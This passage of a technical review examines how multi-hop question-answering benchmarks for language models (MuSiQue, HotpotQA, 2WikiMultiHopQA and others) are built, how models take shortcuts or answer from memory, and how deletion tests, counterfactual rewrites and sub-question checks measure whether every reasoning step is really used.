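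*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) changes the answer rather than the distractors. In most multi-hop datasets, the answer is a stretch of the supplied text, so a model can guess it by finding a phrase of the right type. *MoreHopQA* adds a calculation to two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" becomes a question about the date three weeks after that birth. The answer changes from 27 September 1601 to 18 October 1601, which appears in neither of the supplied paragraphs. People checked the 1,118 questions in the final dataset and corrected many of them.

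On a sample of 150, GPT-4 got 88.7% of the original questions exactly right and 73.3% of the extended ones. People averaged 84.3% on the extended questions. The new dataset is more challenging, as Schnitzler and colleagues conclude, but the extra difficulty seems to come almost entirely from the added calculation. GPT-4 got 82.0% of the added steps right when it was given them separately. If its errors on the two parts were independent, it would get 72.7% of the combined questions right (0.887 × 0.820), close to its actual 73.3%. The same estimate for Llama-3-70B is 58.9%, and it scored 59.2%.

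Requiring a computed answer doesn't remove the earlier shortcut either. If the paragraphs contain only one plausible date, a model can guess that date and add three weeks.

Schnitzler and colleagues also report that in 28.7% of cases GPT-4 answered the two-hop question but failed one of its two sub-questions, which they call shortcut reasoning. Some of these failures are probably differences in wording. On the first sub-question, GPT-4 scored 72.7% on exact match but 84.0 on F1, so many of the answers marked wrong shared words with the reference answer.

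### What composed questions lose

This control makes the questions sound less like something a person would ask. One four-hop MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in Brazil, but identifies Brazil only as the colonial holding on Aruba's continent "that was governed by Prazeres's country". MuSiQue questions are also longer, averaging 18.1 tokens against 15.8 for HotpotQA, according to *Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models for Open-domain Multi-hop Reasoning* (2023). Templates produce shorter questions, averaging 12.0 tokens in 2WikiMultiHopQA, but these can be awkward too. *Memory Injections* (2023) used that dataset's triples to generate prompts such as "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", found many grammatical flaws in them, and added 106 handwritten pairs.

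Awkward wording is acceptable in a test of whether a model connects facts, since people still score 78 F1 on MuSiQue. It is a bigger problem for predicting how a model will handle questions from real users, who rarely identify Brazil through a reference to Aruba.

Wrong links between the parts are a more serious problem. Schnitzler and colleagues give three examples from MuSiQue. One question asks for the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. The author is Mark Shand and the stored answer is Clio Goldsmith, but the supplied paragraph about Goldsmith doesn't mention Shand. In another, the only evidence that two actors are married is that they starred in the same film. The last asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The only accepted answer is Mike Medavoy, one of the company's five founders.

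The first filter was meant to catch errors like these, but it only discards questions that no model can answer. A model asked to find someone's spouse in a paragraph about Clio Goldsmith will probably answer "Clio Goldsmith", whether or not the paragraph supports it. Careful readers lose points on such questions, so human error doesn't explain the whole gap between human scores and a perfect score on MuSiQue.

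Composed questions also follow a small number of patterns, which a system can exploit. MuSiQue questions come in six shapes, and some are much more common than others. Of the 512 three-hop questions that *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) drew from the training set, 437 had the same shape. 2WikiMultiHopQA builds its compositional questions from 13 possible first relations and 22 possible second ones. A system may not even need to work out the pattern from the question. The agent in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) reads the number of hops from the question's identifier in the MuSiQue file and plans that many steps, but a user's question would not come with that number.

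When Trivedi and colleagues gave their step-by-step model the correct list of sub-questions, its F1 on MuSiQue rose by 9.4 points but was still about 20 points below human performance. Most of the remaining difficulty was in answering the sub-questions.

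## Removing the evidence: do correct answers depend on every hop?

If a model needs every hop of a question, deleting the evidence for any one hop should make it fail. Tao and colleagues tried this in 2026 on three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. On the standard multi-hop sets, most of the answers that had been correct stayed correct.

### The deletion test

Tao and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a hop can be necessary. It is conceptually necessary if the text no longer leads to the answer once the evidence for that hop is gone. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model if the model answers correctly with the full text and fails without that evidence. A dataset designer can try to guarantee conceptual necessity, but a model that remembers or guesses the missing fact can still do without the hop. The test for behavioural necessity goes like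 this:

1. Give the model the question with its full text, and keep the questions it answers correctly.
2. Delete the evidence for one hop and ask again. Put that evidence back and do the same for each of the other hops.
3. As a control, delete unrelated text of similar length and ask again. If the model fails here too, the failures in step 2 may come from losing text in general.

The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of hops whose removal makes the model fail. Suppose the model answers N questions correctly with the full text, and b of the h deletions on a given question make it fail. Then

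BNR = (1/N) × (sum of b/h over the N questions).

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly. One of two deletions breaks the first answer, one of four breaks the second, and none of three breaks the third. The BNR is (1/2 + 1/4 + 0/3) / 3 = 25%. Every question counts equally, however many hops it has. Pooling all nine deletions would give 2/9, or 22%, because each question would then count in proportion to its number of hops.

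In MuSiQue, the experimenters deleted one whole gold paragraph at a time. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they deleted only the marked supporting sentences from one article and left the rest of that paragraph. They told the models to answer from the passages and output only the answer. Another language model graded the replies that differed from the stored answer.

### Results on five question sets

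The table shows averages over the three models. Two of the sets are adversarial, with false chains of reasoning added to the text. One is FalseCoTQA (2025), which uses MuSiQue questions, and the other is the false-chain version of HotpotQA by Bhuiya and colleagues.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one hop's evidence deleted | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
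| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 17.0% |
| FalseCoTQA | 300 | 63.8% | 36.3% | 59.9% | 43.5% |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 300 | 87.8% | 44.8% | 86.4% | 48.9% |

On the three standard sets, deleting unrelated text changed accuracy by at most half a point, so the models were not failing just because the text was shorter. The models also had similar BNRs, ranging from 15.6% to 17.2% on HotpotQA.

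The accuracy columns cover all the questions, while BNR covers only those the model got right with the full text. Accuracy after deletion therefore includes answers that changed from wrong to right. Without them, MuSiQue's accuracy after deletion would be about 63.5% (0.874 × 0.726) instead of 65.4%. Some of these changes are probably random, and random changes also turn right answers wrong. On MuSiQue, between 2% and 3% of right answers became wrong after the control deletion, so a small part of the 27.4% probably has nothing to do with the missing hop.

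### Why answers survive

Skipping to the last hop, as the single-paragraph BERT did, can't fully explain these low figures. A model that relied entirely on the text but needed only the paragraph with the answer would fail one deletion in two on a two-hop question, one in three on a three-hop question and one in four on a four-hop question. The MuSiQue sample has 430, 244 and 116 questions of these lengths, so this model's BNR would be about 41%. The tested models averaged 27.4%, so on many questions they must have given the right answer after the paragraph that was supposed to contain it had been deleted.

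The gap is wider on HotpotQA, where the same reader would score about 50% and the models averaged 16.6%. With two deletions per question, 16.6% is about 33 failures per 100 questions. Even if every failure came from deleting the sentences with the answer, the models would have kept their answers after about two-thirds of those deletions.

HotpotQA's Mother Love Bone question, whose answer is "Malfunkshun", shows two ways a model can still answer correctly after evidence is removed. If the marked sentences about Mother Love Bone are deleted, a reader can still answer in one hop from the words "later of Mother Love Bone" in the paragraph on the Malfunkshun album. Deleting the two marked sentences about the album instead leaves only a sentence in that paragraph about who compiled and released the album, so a model that still answers "Malfunkshun" must have remembered the name or found it in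 another paragraph.

Such a second source is easy to overlook because annotators record one route to the answer, and nobody checks every other sentence for another. HotpotQA's distractors come from a search for the question's own words, so some may well repeat a deleted fact.

Surface cues also still work after a deletion. Without the paragraph on the Congolese nature reserve, the bonobo is still the only animal in the text with a former name.

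Guessing helps most on comparison questions. If one person's birth date is removed from the evidence for "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", a model that guesses will still be right about half the time. About half of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are comparisons, so guessing would limit BNR on that dataset to around 75% even for a model that had no memorized facts and needed every paragraph. The measured BNR is 17.0%, so guessing explains only a small part of the correct answers that survive.

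The two adversarial sets have higher BNRs, and the false chains probably account for much of the difference. These chains stay in the text after a deletion, so a model without the right evidence can still follow a complete chain to a wrong answer. On the original questions, the same model would have had few alternatives to the right answer.

### Answering from memory

Yang and colleagues took HotpotQA's paragraphs from an October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Any model whose training data includes a later copy was probably trained on most of them, and their facts often appear elsewhere on the web.

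Tests without any text show how much models can answer from memory. GPT-4o-mini's 29.4% exact match on HotpotQA is at the low end. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a correctness score of 0.67 out of 1 on a version of HotpotQA when the model had no passages and could use its own knowledge. The same model scored close to zero on questions about company finances, whose answers it had not memorized. MuSiQue's filters were meant to remove questions that a model could answer from memory, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites an F1 above 26 for Llama 3.3 70B with no documents.

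Models know even more of the individual facts. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended two-hop MuSiQue questions to four steps, at least one of which is a calculation, and tested models on each step separately. GPT-5.4 chose the right option out of four on about 85% to 87% of the first three steps, even when it had to answer immediately. Corrected for lucky guesses, that means it knew about 80% of these answers. On the last step, it chose correctly 66% of the time.

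A model that still answers correctly after a supporting fact is deleted has therefore not necessarily skipped a hop. It may remember the missing fact and properly combine it with the one it still has, as Trivedi and colleagues conceded about their probe for disconnected reasoning.

A model's memory can also differ from the benchmark because the facts have changed. One HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for. The player is Buddy Hield, and the 2017 paragraph lists his team as the Sacramento Kings, whom he left in 2022. A model that answers without this paragraph and correctly recalls a later team will be marked wrong, and BNR will count the hop as necessary even though the model had identified the player.

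#### Knowing the facts or knowing the test

A model tested without the supporting text may know the facts from reading about the subject, or its training data may have included the test question and answer, which researchers call contamination. Its score doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, without search, DeepSeek reached 36.65% exact match on 3,869 questions used to test search agents, while Qwen3-32B reached 18.58%. It treats DeepSeek's score as a sign that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks, and so uses Qwen3-32B to write the final answers in its experiments. But a model that had learned Wikipedia's contents well and never seen the questions could also score well. The paper also concludes from Qwen's lower score that its answers depend on the retrieved text. The score doesn't show this, since Qwen answered nearly a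 fifth of the questions correctly without any retrieved text.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is more careful about this inference, noting that answering without tools does not prove memorization. With tools switched off and four attempts per question, models' success rates on four search benchmarks ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. A single final score does not show how much a model gained from searching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching, while MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools on BrowseComp, one of the four benchmarks, but gained only 28.5 points there.

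Models that recite a test provide stronger evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports examples from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model that had not yet been through the later stages of training. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the model wrote out more of the test's questions, with their options and correct answers. After a problem from the mathematics set GSM8K, it continued with the next test problems and their worked solutions. None of this was in the prompt. Neither test is multi-hop, but HotpotQA's development questions and answers are also public, so a model could memorize them too.

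Yun and colleagues report a multi-hop case in which a language model given no supporting text answered "Mike Medavoy" when asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. MuSiQue's answer key accepts only Medavoy, although the company had five founders. The model may have learned the answer key, or Medavoy may simply be the founder mentioned most often in texts about the company. One match among five possible answers is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

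### Questions with altered facts

Researchers can change the facts in a text so that a model's remembered answer is wrong. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and had a model write new two-, three- and four-hop questions. GPT-4 got 69.9% exact match on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 53.1% on the new two-hop ones. But the new questions may be harder for other reasons, since a different author wrote them about different passages.

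For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they altered 300 passages from HotpotQA itself and scored the models after each stage of the rewriting. Yun and colleagues did something similar with MuSiQue. They kept the original questions, invented a fictional answer for every hop, and had a model rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. For the question about *UHF*, this method would keep the film but invent its distributor and the distributor's founder.

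| Source of the passages | Model | Exact match, real facts | Exact match, altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 71.4% | 65.6% |
| HotpotQA (Wu and colleagues) | o1-preview | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| MuSiQue (Yun and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| MuSiQue (Yun and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 24.8% |

The drops of six to ten points are much smaller than the scores that models get from memory alone, and not all of each drop comes from losing the help of memory. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, translating the altered passages back and forth lowered GPT-4's score by another two points and o1-preview's by three. Translation should not change the facts, so the models may have been relying on familiar sentences, but the translation may also have made the text harder to follow. Yun and colleagues report Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the final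 version of their questions, which also has false chains, as 47.7% in one place and 44.3% in another. They did confirm that memory was no use on the altered questions, since both models scored zero without the text.

The altered text also contradicts what a model has learned. A model that has memorized who distributed *UHF* may name the real company's founder despite the passage. The resulting drop in score reflects a failure to follow the text and is weak evidence of how much memory helped on the original questions.

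Gu and colleagues' SynthWorlds avoids this conflict by renaming people and places. A program used a connected set of facts from Wikidata to produce two versions of 6,290 documents, identical except for the names and dates. In one, Geoffrey Hinton worked in Toronto, and in the other he is called Caleb Ardent and the city is Metrovale. The names stay consistent, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers wrote 1,200 multi-hop questions in both versions, with two to four steps each, and tested six models.

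Without any documents, the models scored about 20 F1 on the real names and close to zero on the invented ones. When Gu and colleagues gave them ten documents, made up of the gold documents and distractors, the scores were equal or higher with the invented names. The researchers suggest that real names can bring up remembered facts that interfere with reading. The models again did better on real names when they had to search for the documents themselves, mainly because the search worked less well on the invented names.

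This result seems to conflict with the drops that Wu, Yun and their colleagues found, but differences in method could explain the conflict. In SynthWorlds, both versions come from the same generated text, so clumsy rewriting would affect both equally, and nothing in the renamed version contradicts what a model knows about a real person. The result also fits with the low BNRs, because a model can read the text properly when it is all there and fall back on memory only when part of it is missing.

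### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions, aiming to make every hop necessary. Their main example is about a man whose son wrote a manuscript that a museum displays.

1. **New names.** They replace the names in the question, the relevant facts and the answer with invented ones. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum.
2. **Split relations.** They divide some facts into two statements that are useless separately. One says that the manuscript, *Winter Letters*, has entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another that the venue for entry E7 is Harbor Museum. At least half of a question's hops, including the last, get this treatment. The question still has the same number of hops.
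3. **Complete competing paths.** For each hop, they add an alternative that almost fits and continues to a different answer. Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, but his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A model that just looks for a museum now finds two, and it has to check whether the writer is the son or the nephew.
4. **Placement.** They insert the new sentences into the original passages, which otherwise keep their text, and check that the sentences match the plan and create no second correct answer.

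They did not use the models' results to choose which questions to keep. Keeping only the questions on which deletions made models fail would have guaranteed a high BNR. Two people checked a sample of 100 finished questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell from 87.4% to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model, so the models still answered most questions correctly. Deleting unrelated text preserved about 90% of correct answers, while deleting a hop's evidence preserved about 6%.

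Models answer fewer questions correctly on a harder test, and those questions may not be representative. Tao and colleagues therefore recalculated BNR using only the questions each model had answered correctly in both versions (482 to 599, depending on the model). BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points.

When the models got a rebuilt question wrong, 64% to 70% of their answers exactly matched the end of one of the planned competing paths. The older GPT-4o, tested on 353 of the questions, fell from 62.6% to 17.8%. The rebuilt questions also separate the three newer models better, with scores spanning 15.0 points, up from 2.6 on the original questions.

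#### Which change made the difference?

Tao and colleagues tested the changes separately on a sample of 80 questions, then removed seven because the question or its answer in the key was faulty, leaving 73. One of the seven was "Bancroft's county borders what county?", which has several correct answers but only one in the key. Another was about which team a prize-winning footballer plays for. The key lists Egypt's national side, but models answered with the player's club.

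The experiment used two kinds of competing path. A strict path fails to match the question only at the targeted hop, while a looser path may instead fail to match it at a later hop.

| Version of the 73 questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three 2026 models | BNR, three 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Evidence rewritten, no competing paths | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
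| With looser competing paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With strict competing paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence raised BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%, while the accuracy of the 2026 models fell by only about two points. A reader who used the text but needed only the paragraph containing the answer would have a BNR of about 41% on this mix of questions. The models were well below that on the original questions and well above it after the rewriting. This is good evidence that the models had been answering from memory when the answer was deleted, and that they use more than the last hop when they can't remember. The rewritten version has both new names and split relations, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

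The competing paths account for nearly all of the remaining increase and most of the added difficulty. The older models lost about seven points to the rewriting and a further 39 to the two kinds of path together, while the 2026 models lost about two and a further ten. Newer models are evidently much better at distinguishing similar relations, such as nephew and son.

#### Longer texts

The method also worked on 81 questions from FRAMES, a set made for testing search, where BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. Tao and colleagues also made 216 questions for very long documents, based on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test with long texts. BNR on these was between 96.5% and 98.1%. When 16 models answered the original and new questions in the same multiple-choice format, the gap between the best and worst models was 13.9 points on the original questions and 59.2 points on the new ones.

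LongBench v2 does not mark the evidence for each hop, so the experimenters could not delete one hop at a time from the original questions. Instead, they removed a random stretch covering 20% of the text, three separate times for each of 100 questions. If an answer depended on one place in the text, it would survive all three deletions with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If the model guessed among the four options whenever it lost the evidence, that probability would rise to 0.85³, or 61%. The actual survival rates were 75% to 82%, so many of the original questions must have sufficient evidence in more than one place or be answerable in some other way. Random deletion is a cruder test than BNR because it can't show which hop a model did without.

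### What BNR leaves open

BNR measures whether a correct answer depends on a piece of text, but Tao and colleagues state that it does not show whether the model used that hop internally. If the model still answers correctly after a sentence is deleted, it may have read that sentence in the full version and not needed it. If it fails, the sentence mattered, but BNR does not show in what order the model connected the facts, or whether it connected them at all before choosing between the candidates.

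The prompt probably affects BNR too. It asked only for an answer and didn't suggest that the text might be insufficient. A model that replied "Unanswerable" whenever a paragraph was missing, as most models in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* did when they had no documents at all, would have a BNR close to 100% even if it remembered every fact. A BNR score therefore applies only to the instructions used, and Tao and colleagues advise reporting it together with accuracy on the full text. Most of their figures also come from a single attempt at each version of a question.

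Deleting a passage from a rebuilt question can remove more than one hop's evidence. The inserted sentences share passages with the original text, so some passages contain sentences from both the right path and a competing one. Deleting one of these passages removes both, so a failure does not always mean that the model lost one fact and followed a competing path that was still there.

The rebuilt questions are also artificial. A passage about a real person may contain an added sentence about someone with an invented name, and a model could learn to read only these added sentences. It would still have to choose between the right path and the competing ones, but in much less text. Few real documents use two separate statements about a catalogue entry to say which museum displays a manuscript, and real questions usually concern people and places that a model has read about. Someone who asks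 when Radiohead's singer was born has no reason to mind if the model already knows who the singer is. The rebuilt questions exclude this prior knowledge by design, so accuracy on them may underestimate how often a model would answer real questions correctly.

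## Checking the intermediate steps

Deleting a passage can show that a model's answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. To learn more, researchers have also collected the sentences a model relied on, its plan for answering the question, its answers to the separate parts, and its written reasoning.

### Supporting sentences

HotpotQA stores the sentences that each question's writer marked as needed, and Yang and colleagues had their systems return such a list along with the answer. They score the list much as they score an answer, counting sentences instead of words. Precision P(sup) is the share of the system's sentences that the writer also marked, and recall R(sup) is the share of the writer's sentences that the system found. A joint score combines the list with the answer:

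P(joint) = P(ans) × P(sup)

R(joint) = R(ans) × R(sup)

joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the list are both exactly right.

For the Mother Love Bone question, the writer marked sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and lists only 1, 2 and 7. All three are correct, so P(sup) = 1, but the system found only three of the five, so R(sup) = 0.6. The answer is exactly right, so joint F1 is (2 × 1 × 0.6) / 1.6 = 0.75, and the missing sentences make joint exact match 0. If the system had answered "band Malfunkshun", P(ans) would fall to 0.5 and joint F1 to (2 × 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.1, or about 0.55.

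In the first case, the system loses a quarter of the credit for leaving out sentences 4 and 6, although the other three are enough to reach the answer.

The 2018 baseline scored as follows on the test sets.

| Setting | Answer F1 | Sentence F1 | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 | 12.04 |
| Full-wiki | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 | 2.63 |

People don't always agree on which sentences support an answer. When Yang and colleagues estimated human performance on HotpotQA, the answers matched exactly 83.6% of the time, but the answer and sentence list both matched only 52.3% of the time. The joint F1, which gives partial credit, was 82.55. They suggest that choosing the sentences is inherently more subjective than answering. Even a system that reasoned perfectly could therefore fail joint exact match on nearly half the questions if it chose sentences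 as a careful person would.

In the same comparison, when the baseline read only the two gold paragraphs, it picked out supporting sentences about as well as a crowd worker but answered less accurately. Finding the right sentences evidently doesn't guarantee that a system can use them. The score also doesn't measure whether the system used the sentences it marked to reach its answer. A system can find "Malfunkshun" from the words "later of Mother Love Bone", mark every sentence about Wood because the names match, and get full marks.

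A list of sentence numbers also leaves out much of the reasoning. It doesn't give the order of the reasoning steps or name the bridge entity, so "1, 2, 4, 6, 7" doesn't show that a reader had to identify Wood. In their 2023 analysis, Ho and colleagues add that sentences contain redundant information, and they favour triples such as (Malfunkshun, lead singer, Andrew Wood), which name the bridge. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes triples, and another dataset, R4C, adds triples written by crowd workers to some HotpotQA questions.

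Triples are harder to score because people word relations differently. R4C's triples contained 4,791 different relations, and 2,526 remained after Ho and colleagues merged variants such as "is in" and "is located in". Training a model to predict both supporting sentences and triples raised its answer F1 from 66.4 to 69.4 on the HotpotQA questions that have triples, and from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the training did not improve the model's answers to sub-questions such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?" Reconstructing the triples correctly helped the model find the right answer in only 37.5% of cases.

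### Written decompositions

StrategyQA breaks each question into a list of sub-questions, with evidence paragraphs for each one that requires a look-up. Geva and colleagues scored searches for that evidence with Recall@10, the share of the evidence paragraphs that appear in the top ten results. Three workers had chosen evidence for each question, so the researchers scored each search against each worker's choice and kept the highest score.

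| Who searched, and with what | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Program, using the question | 0.174 |
| Program, using a decomposition written by a model | 0.195 |
| Program, using the stored decomposition | 0.282 |
| Person, without the decomposition | 0.513 |
| Person, with the decomposition | 0.586 |

The people were members of the research team, and even they found only a little over half of the gold paragraphs, partly because many facts appear in several places. For a given step, the paragraphs chosen by two workers had an average overlap of 0.43 (the number both chose divided by the number chosen by at least one). Keeping the best of three scores partly allows for this.

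The recall score does not account for other strategies, however, because all three workers looked for evidence for the same steps. For the question comparing watermelon growing in Texas and Antarctica, a system might find one paragraph about the Texas harvest and another about the absence of farming in Antarctica. It could answer correctly from these, but its recall would probably be zero if the stored steps were about climate.

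Geva and colleagues evaluated their model's decompositions by reading them, without giving them a numerical score. They found them grammatical and well structured, but often based on the wrong strategy. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", the model's steps were to look up the sea's maximum depth and how deep a lifeboat can dive. Comparing decompositions automatically would be difficult because two people can phrase the same step differently or take different reasoning paths, as StrategyQA's workers did on about a tenth of questions. On those questions, a system that exactly reproduced one worker's decomposition would fail if it were scored against the other's.

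The stored decompositions also have flaws. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged that 17 only restated steps already explicit in the question, or could be written that way, and that 11 might depend on already knowing the answer. They found no logical errors.

### Asking the sub-questions separately

A more direct check is to ask a system each part of a question separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, did this for 1,000 chain questions from HotpotQA's development set:

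1. A model predicted where to cut each question, and a set of rules turned the pieces into two sub-questions.
2. A program looked for the bridge entity, usually the title of one gold paragraph that also appears in the other. This became the answer to the first sub-question. The second has the same answer as the full question.
3. A person corrected the results and removed questions that had wrong answers or did not need two hops.

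One question asks what year Guns N' Roses recorded a promotional song for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days* and the answer is 1999. One system gave the right year but, when asked to name the film, answered *True Lies*, a Schwarzenegger film from a distractor paragraph. Tang and colleagues suggest it may have found "1999" by matching the words "Guns N Roses".

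Tang et al. (2021) tested three of the best systems of the time and counted how many of the correctly answered questions had at least one sub-question that the system got wrong. Exact match penalises harmless differences, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", so they repeated the count with a looser rule that accepts an answer if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when either the predicted or the reference answer contains the other.

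| System | Missed a sub-question, exact match | Missed a sub-question, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% |

Under the looser rule, in about half to two-thirds of these cases the system missed the first sub-question but answered the second correctly, as one would expect if it skipped to the last hop. In others, the system answered the full question correctly but missed the second sub-question, even though that sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer. The system may have been matching words that Tang and colleagues had cut from the full question, or it may have failed because the wording was unfamiliar. Training on HotpotQA gave these systems little practice with short, simple questions, so a missed sub-question doesn't prove that the system skipped a hop.

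In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) put the same sub-questions to Google's Gemma-3-27B. They first removed every question that their models could answer with a gold document missing, and then supplied only the gold documents. In English, Gemma missed at least one sub-question in about 12% of the cases where its final answer was correct. The drop from Tang and colleagues' figures can't be due entirely to the newer model, because Gemma had no distractors like *True Lies* to confuse it.

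The proportion was higher when the documents were in a different language from the question. For questions in Chinese, 33% of the correct answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question alone. To test whether the model had ignored the document containing the bridge, Meng and colleagues removed pieces of each document and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The bridge document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and usually more when the model had missed the first sub-question than when it had answered every question correctly. A model can therefore use the bridge document to reach the answer and still fail to name the bridge when asked.

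### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

The opposite failure is to answer every sub-question and still miss the full question. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, named it the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions with every sub-question right but the full question wrong) / (questions with every sub-question right)

Suppose a model knows both facts needed for each of 100 questions, such as who sings for Radiohead and when he was born. If it answers only 60 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Press and colleagues found roughly this gap for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, when it had no supporting text. Larger versions knew more of the individual facts, but the gap stayed about the same. The same paper introduced Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that a popular search engine answered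 wrongly, although Wikipedia contained both facts for each. The researchers wanted questions whose facts nobody had already combined on a web page.

Combining the steps seems to be easier when the text is supplied. By the looser rule, Tang and colleagues' counts imply gaps of only 8% to 10% for their three systems, which were given the paragraphs.

Without supporting text, small recent models have gaps close to GPT-3's. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B each correctly answered all 40 single-hop questions behind 20 two-hop chains, but only 12 and 11 of the combined questions. The gaps are therefore 40% and 45%, though with only 20 chains, one question changes the figure by five points. The models often stopped at the bridge entity. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model might answer "Denmark". *How Do Language Models Compose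 Functions?* (2025) also found a gap in newer models across a wider range of tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year.

#### Checking that the model really knows the parts

A model can answer a sub-question correctly by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a question only if the model consistently gave every underlying fact correctly across several wordings and also answered each sub-question separately. Without the check on wordings, 15% to 44% more of the counted questions would have rested on facts the model did not reliably know.

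The 390 questions concern dates and the order of events, and the models had to answer them without being given any text to read. Three models of similar size recalled about the same share of the facts but differed greatly in how well they combined two of them.

| Model | Facts known stably | Questions counted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 12.0% |
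| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 47.4% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the final stages of training. Qwen3 learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded verified answers, while DeepHermes learned to imitate written reasoning. But the models also had different starting points, and the sample is small, with DeepHermes missing nine of 19 questions. These two-fact questions appear to be comparisons, like "which came first, the telephone or flight?", so a model that knew both dates but guessed the answer would miss about half, as DeepHermes did. None of them are chain questions, so the results don't show how well these models find a bridge.

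Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the failures by a factor of three to five, so the models probably had at least some ability to combine the facts.

Yu and colleagues also supplied the facts in the prompt, using invented people and places, to check that recall was not the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all the sub-questions correctly for 36 of 165 questions, and the paper reports that it missed 88.9% of those 36 when asked the full question. However, the paper's per-task results add up to 28 misses, or 78%. Either rate is very high, but it covers fewer than a quarter of the questions, and the test used invented family trees and map positions, which are unlike typical Wikipedia questions.

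Meng and colleagues report "compositional failure" rates of up to 18% of wrong answers, while Press and colleagues calculate their gap as a share of the questions whose parts the model answered correctly. An 18% rate on the first measure could go with a much higher or lower gap on the second, depending on how many questions the model got right overall.

### Scoring every step

OmanicBench, the evaluation set of *Omanic*, stores a checked answer for each step of 967 four-step questions. One question asks which political party was founded in the country of the author of *Candida* *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees one can form from seven people.

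1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues had ten trained students spend about 300 hours checking the questions, the answers and the links between steps. The researchers tested models on the separate steps in two ways. In independent evaluation, the model receives the correct answers to earlier steps. In chain evaluation, it works from its own earlier answers, so a model that answers that Shaw is a British citizen would then look for a British party.

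When the models answered immediately, their average error rate on step 4 was 33.0% in chain evaluation. It was 4.7 points lower in independent evaluation, where they had the right answers to steps 1 to 3, so about a seventh of the step 4 errors in chain evaluation came from earlier mistakes. Gu and colleagues see the remaining errors as evidence of a bottleneck in later reasoning, but the last steps may just be harder. In the example, step 4 requires a subtraction and then recalling a party founded in 1933, which is arguably two steps.

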